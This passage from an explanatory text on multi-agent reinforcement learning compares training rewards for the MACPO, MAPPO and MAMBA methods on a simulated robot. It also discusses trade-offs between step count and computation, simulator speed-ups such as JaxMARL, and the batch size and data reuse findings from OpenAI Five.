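The same paper divides a simulated four-legged robot among either two agents with four joints each or four agents with two joints each. The robot has the same eight joints in both cases, so the larger team has no additional joint actions. After a million steps, the average rewards were:

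| Method | 2 agents, 4 joints each | 4 agents, 2 joints each |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO, without a world model | 268 | 374 |
| MAPPO with a cost limit | 439 | 562 |
| MAMBA with a cost limit | 1,836 | 1,574 |

With twice as many agents, rewards were higher for two methods and lower for the third, whose results varied widely between runs. Three runs per method are too few to establish the effect, but the results show no sign of a large penalty when adding agents does not add decisions.

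### Fewer steps or cheaper steps

The total computation in a training run depends on the number of steps and the computation per step, and a method can reduce one while increasing the other. MAMBA needs fewer steps but more computation for each, because it also has to train its world model and use it to generate simulated experience.

Suppose a model-free method needs two million steps to learn a task and a model-based method needs 100,000. In a fast simulator, each step takes 1 millisecond to simulate, plus 1 millisecond of learning for the model-free method or 50 for the model-based one. The model-free method then finishes in 67 minutes and the model-based method in 85. On real robots, where each step takes a tenth of a second instead of 1 millisecond, the model-free method needs 56 hours and the model-based method about four.

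Fast simulators reduce the time each step of experience takes. JaxMARL, a software library released in 2023, runs both the environments and the learning on a graphics processor, which avoids moving data between processors. Its developers found that a typical training run finished about 14 times as fast as with earlier software. When they trained many teams at once on the same processor, the speed-up per run reached 12,500-fold. The agents still needed about as much experience as before. For a task like the combination lock, a 12,500-fold speed-up would offset the extra training time from adding about six agents with five actions each.

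Larger batches can shorten training while using more experience. In an early phase of training, Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times as large let OpenAI Five reach a given skill level with 40% as many updates. Each update used eight times as much data, so total experience rose by a factor of 3.2. Using more experience to finish sooner makes sense for a team with thousands of processors and a deadline, but not when the experience comes from robots that wear out.

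When OpenAI Five trained on the same data two or three times, learning could take twice as long, and with eight uses the system might never produce a competent policy. Data only a few minutes out of date also slowed learning considerably. The researchers therefore designed the system to use each step about once before replacing it with a new one, which is part of the reason the project needed 45,000 years of play.
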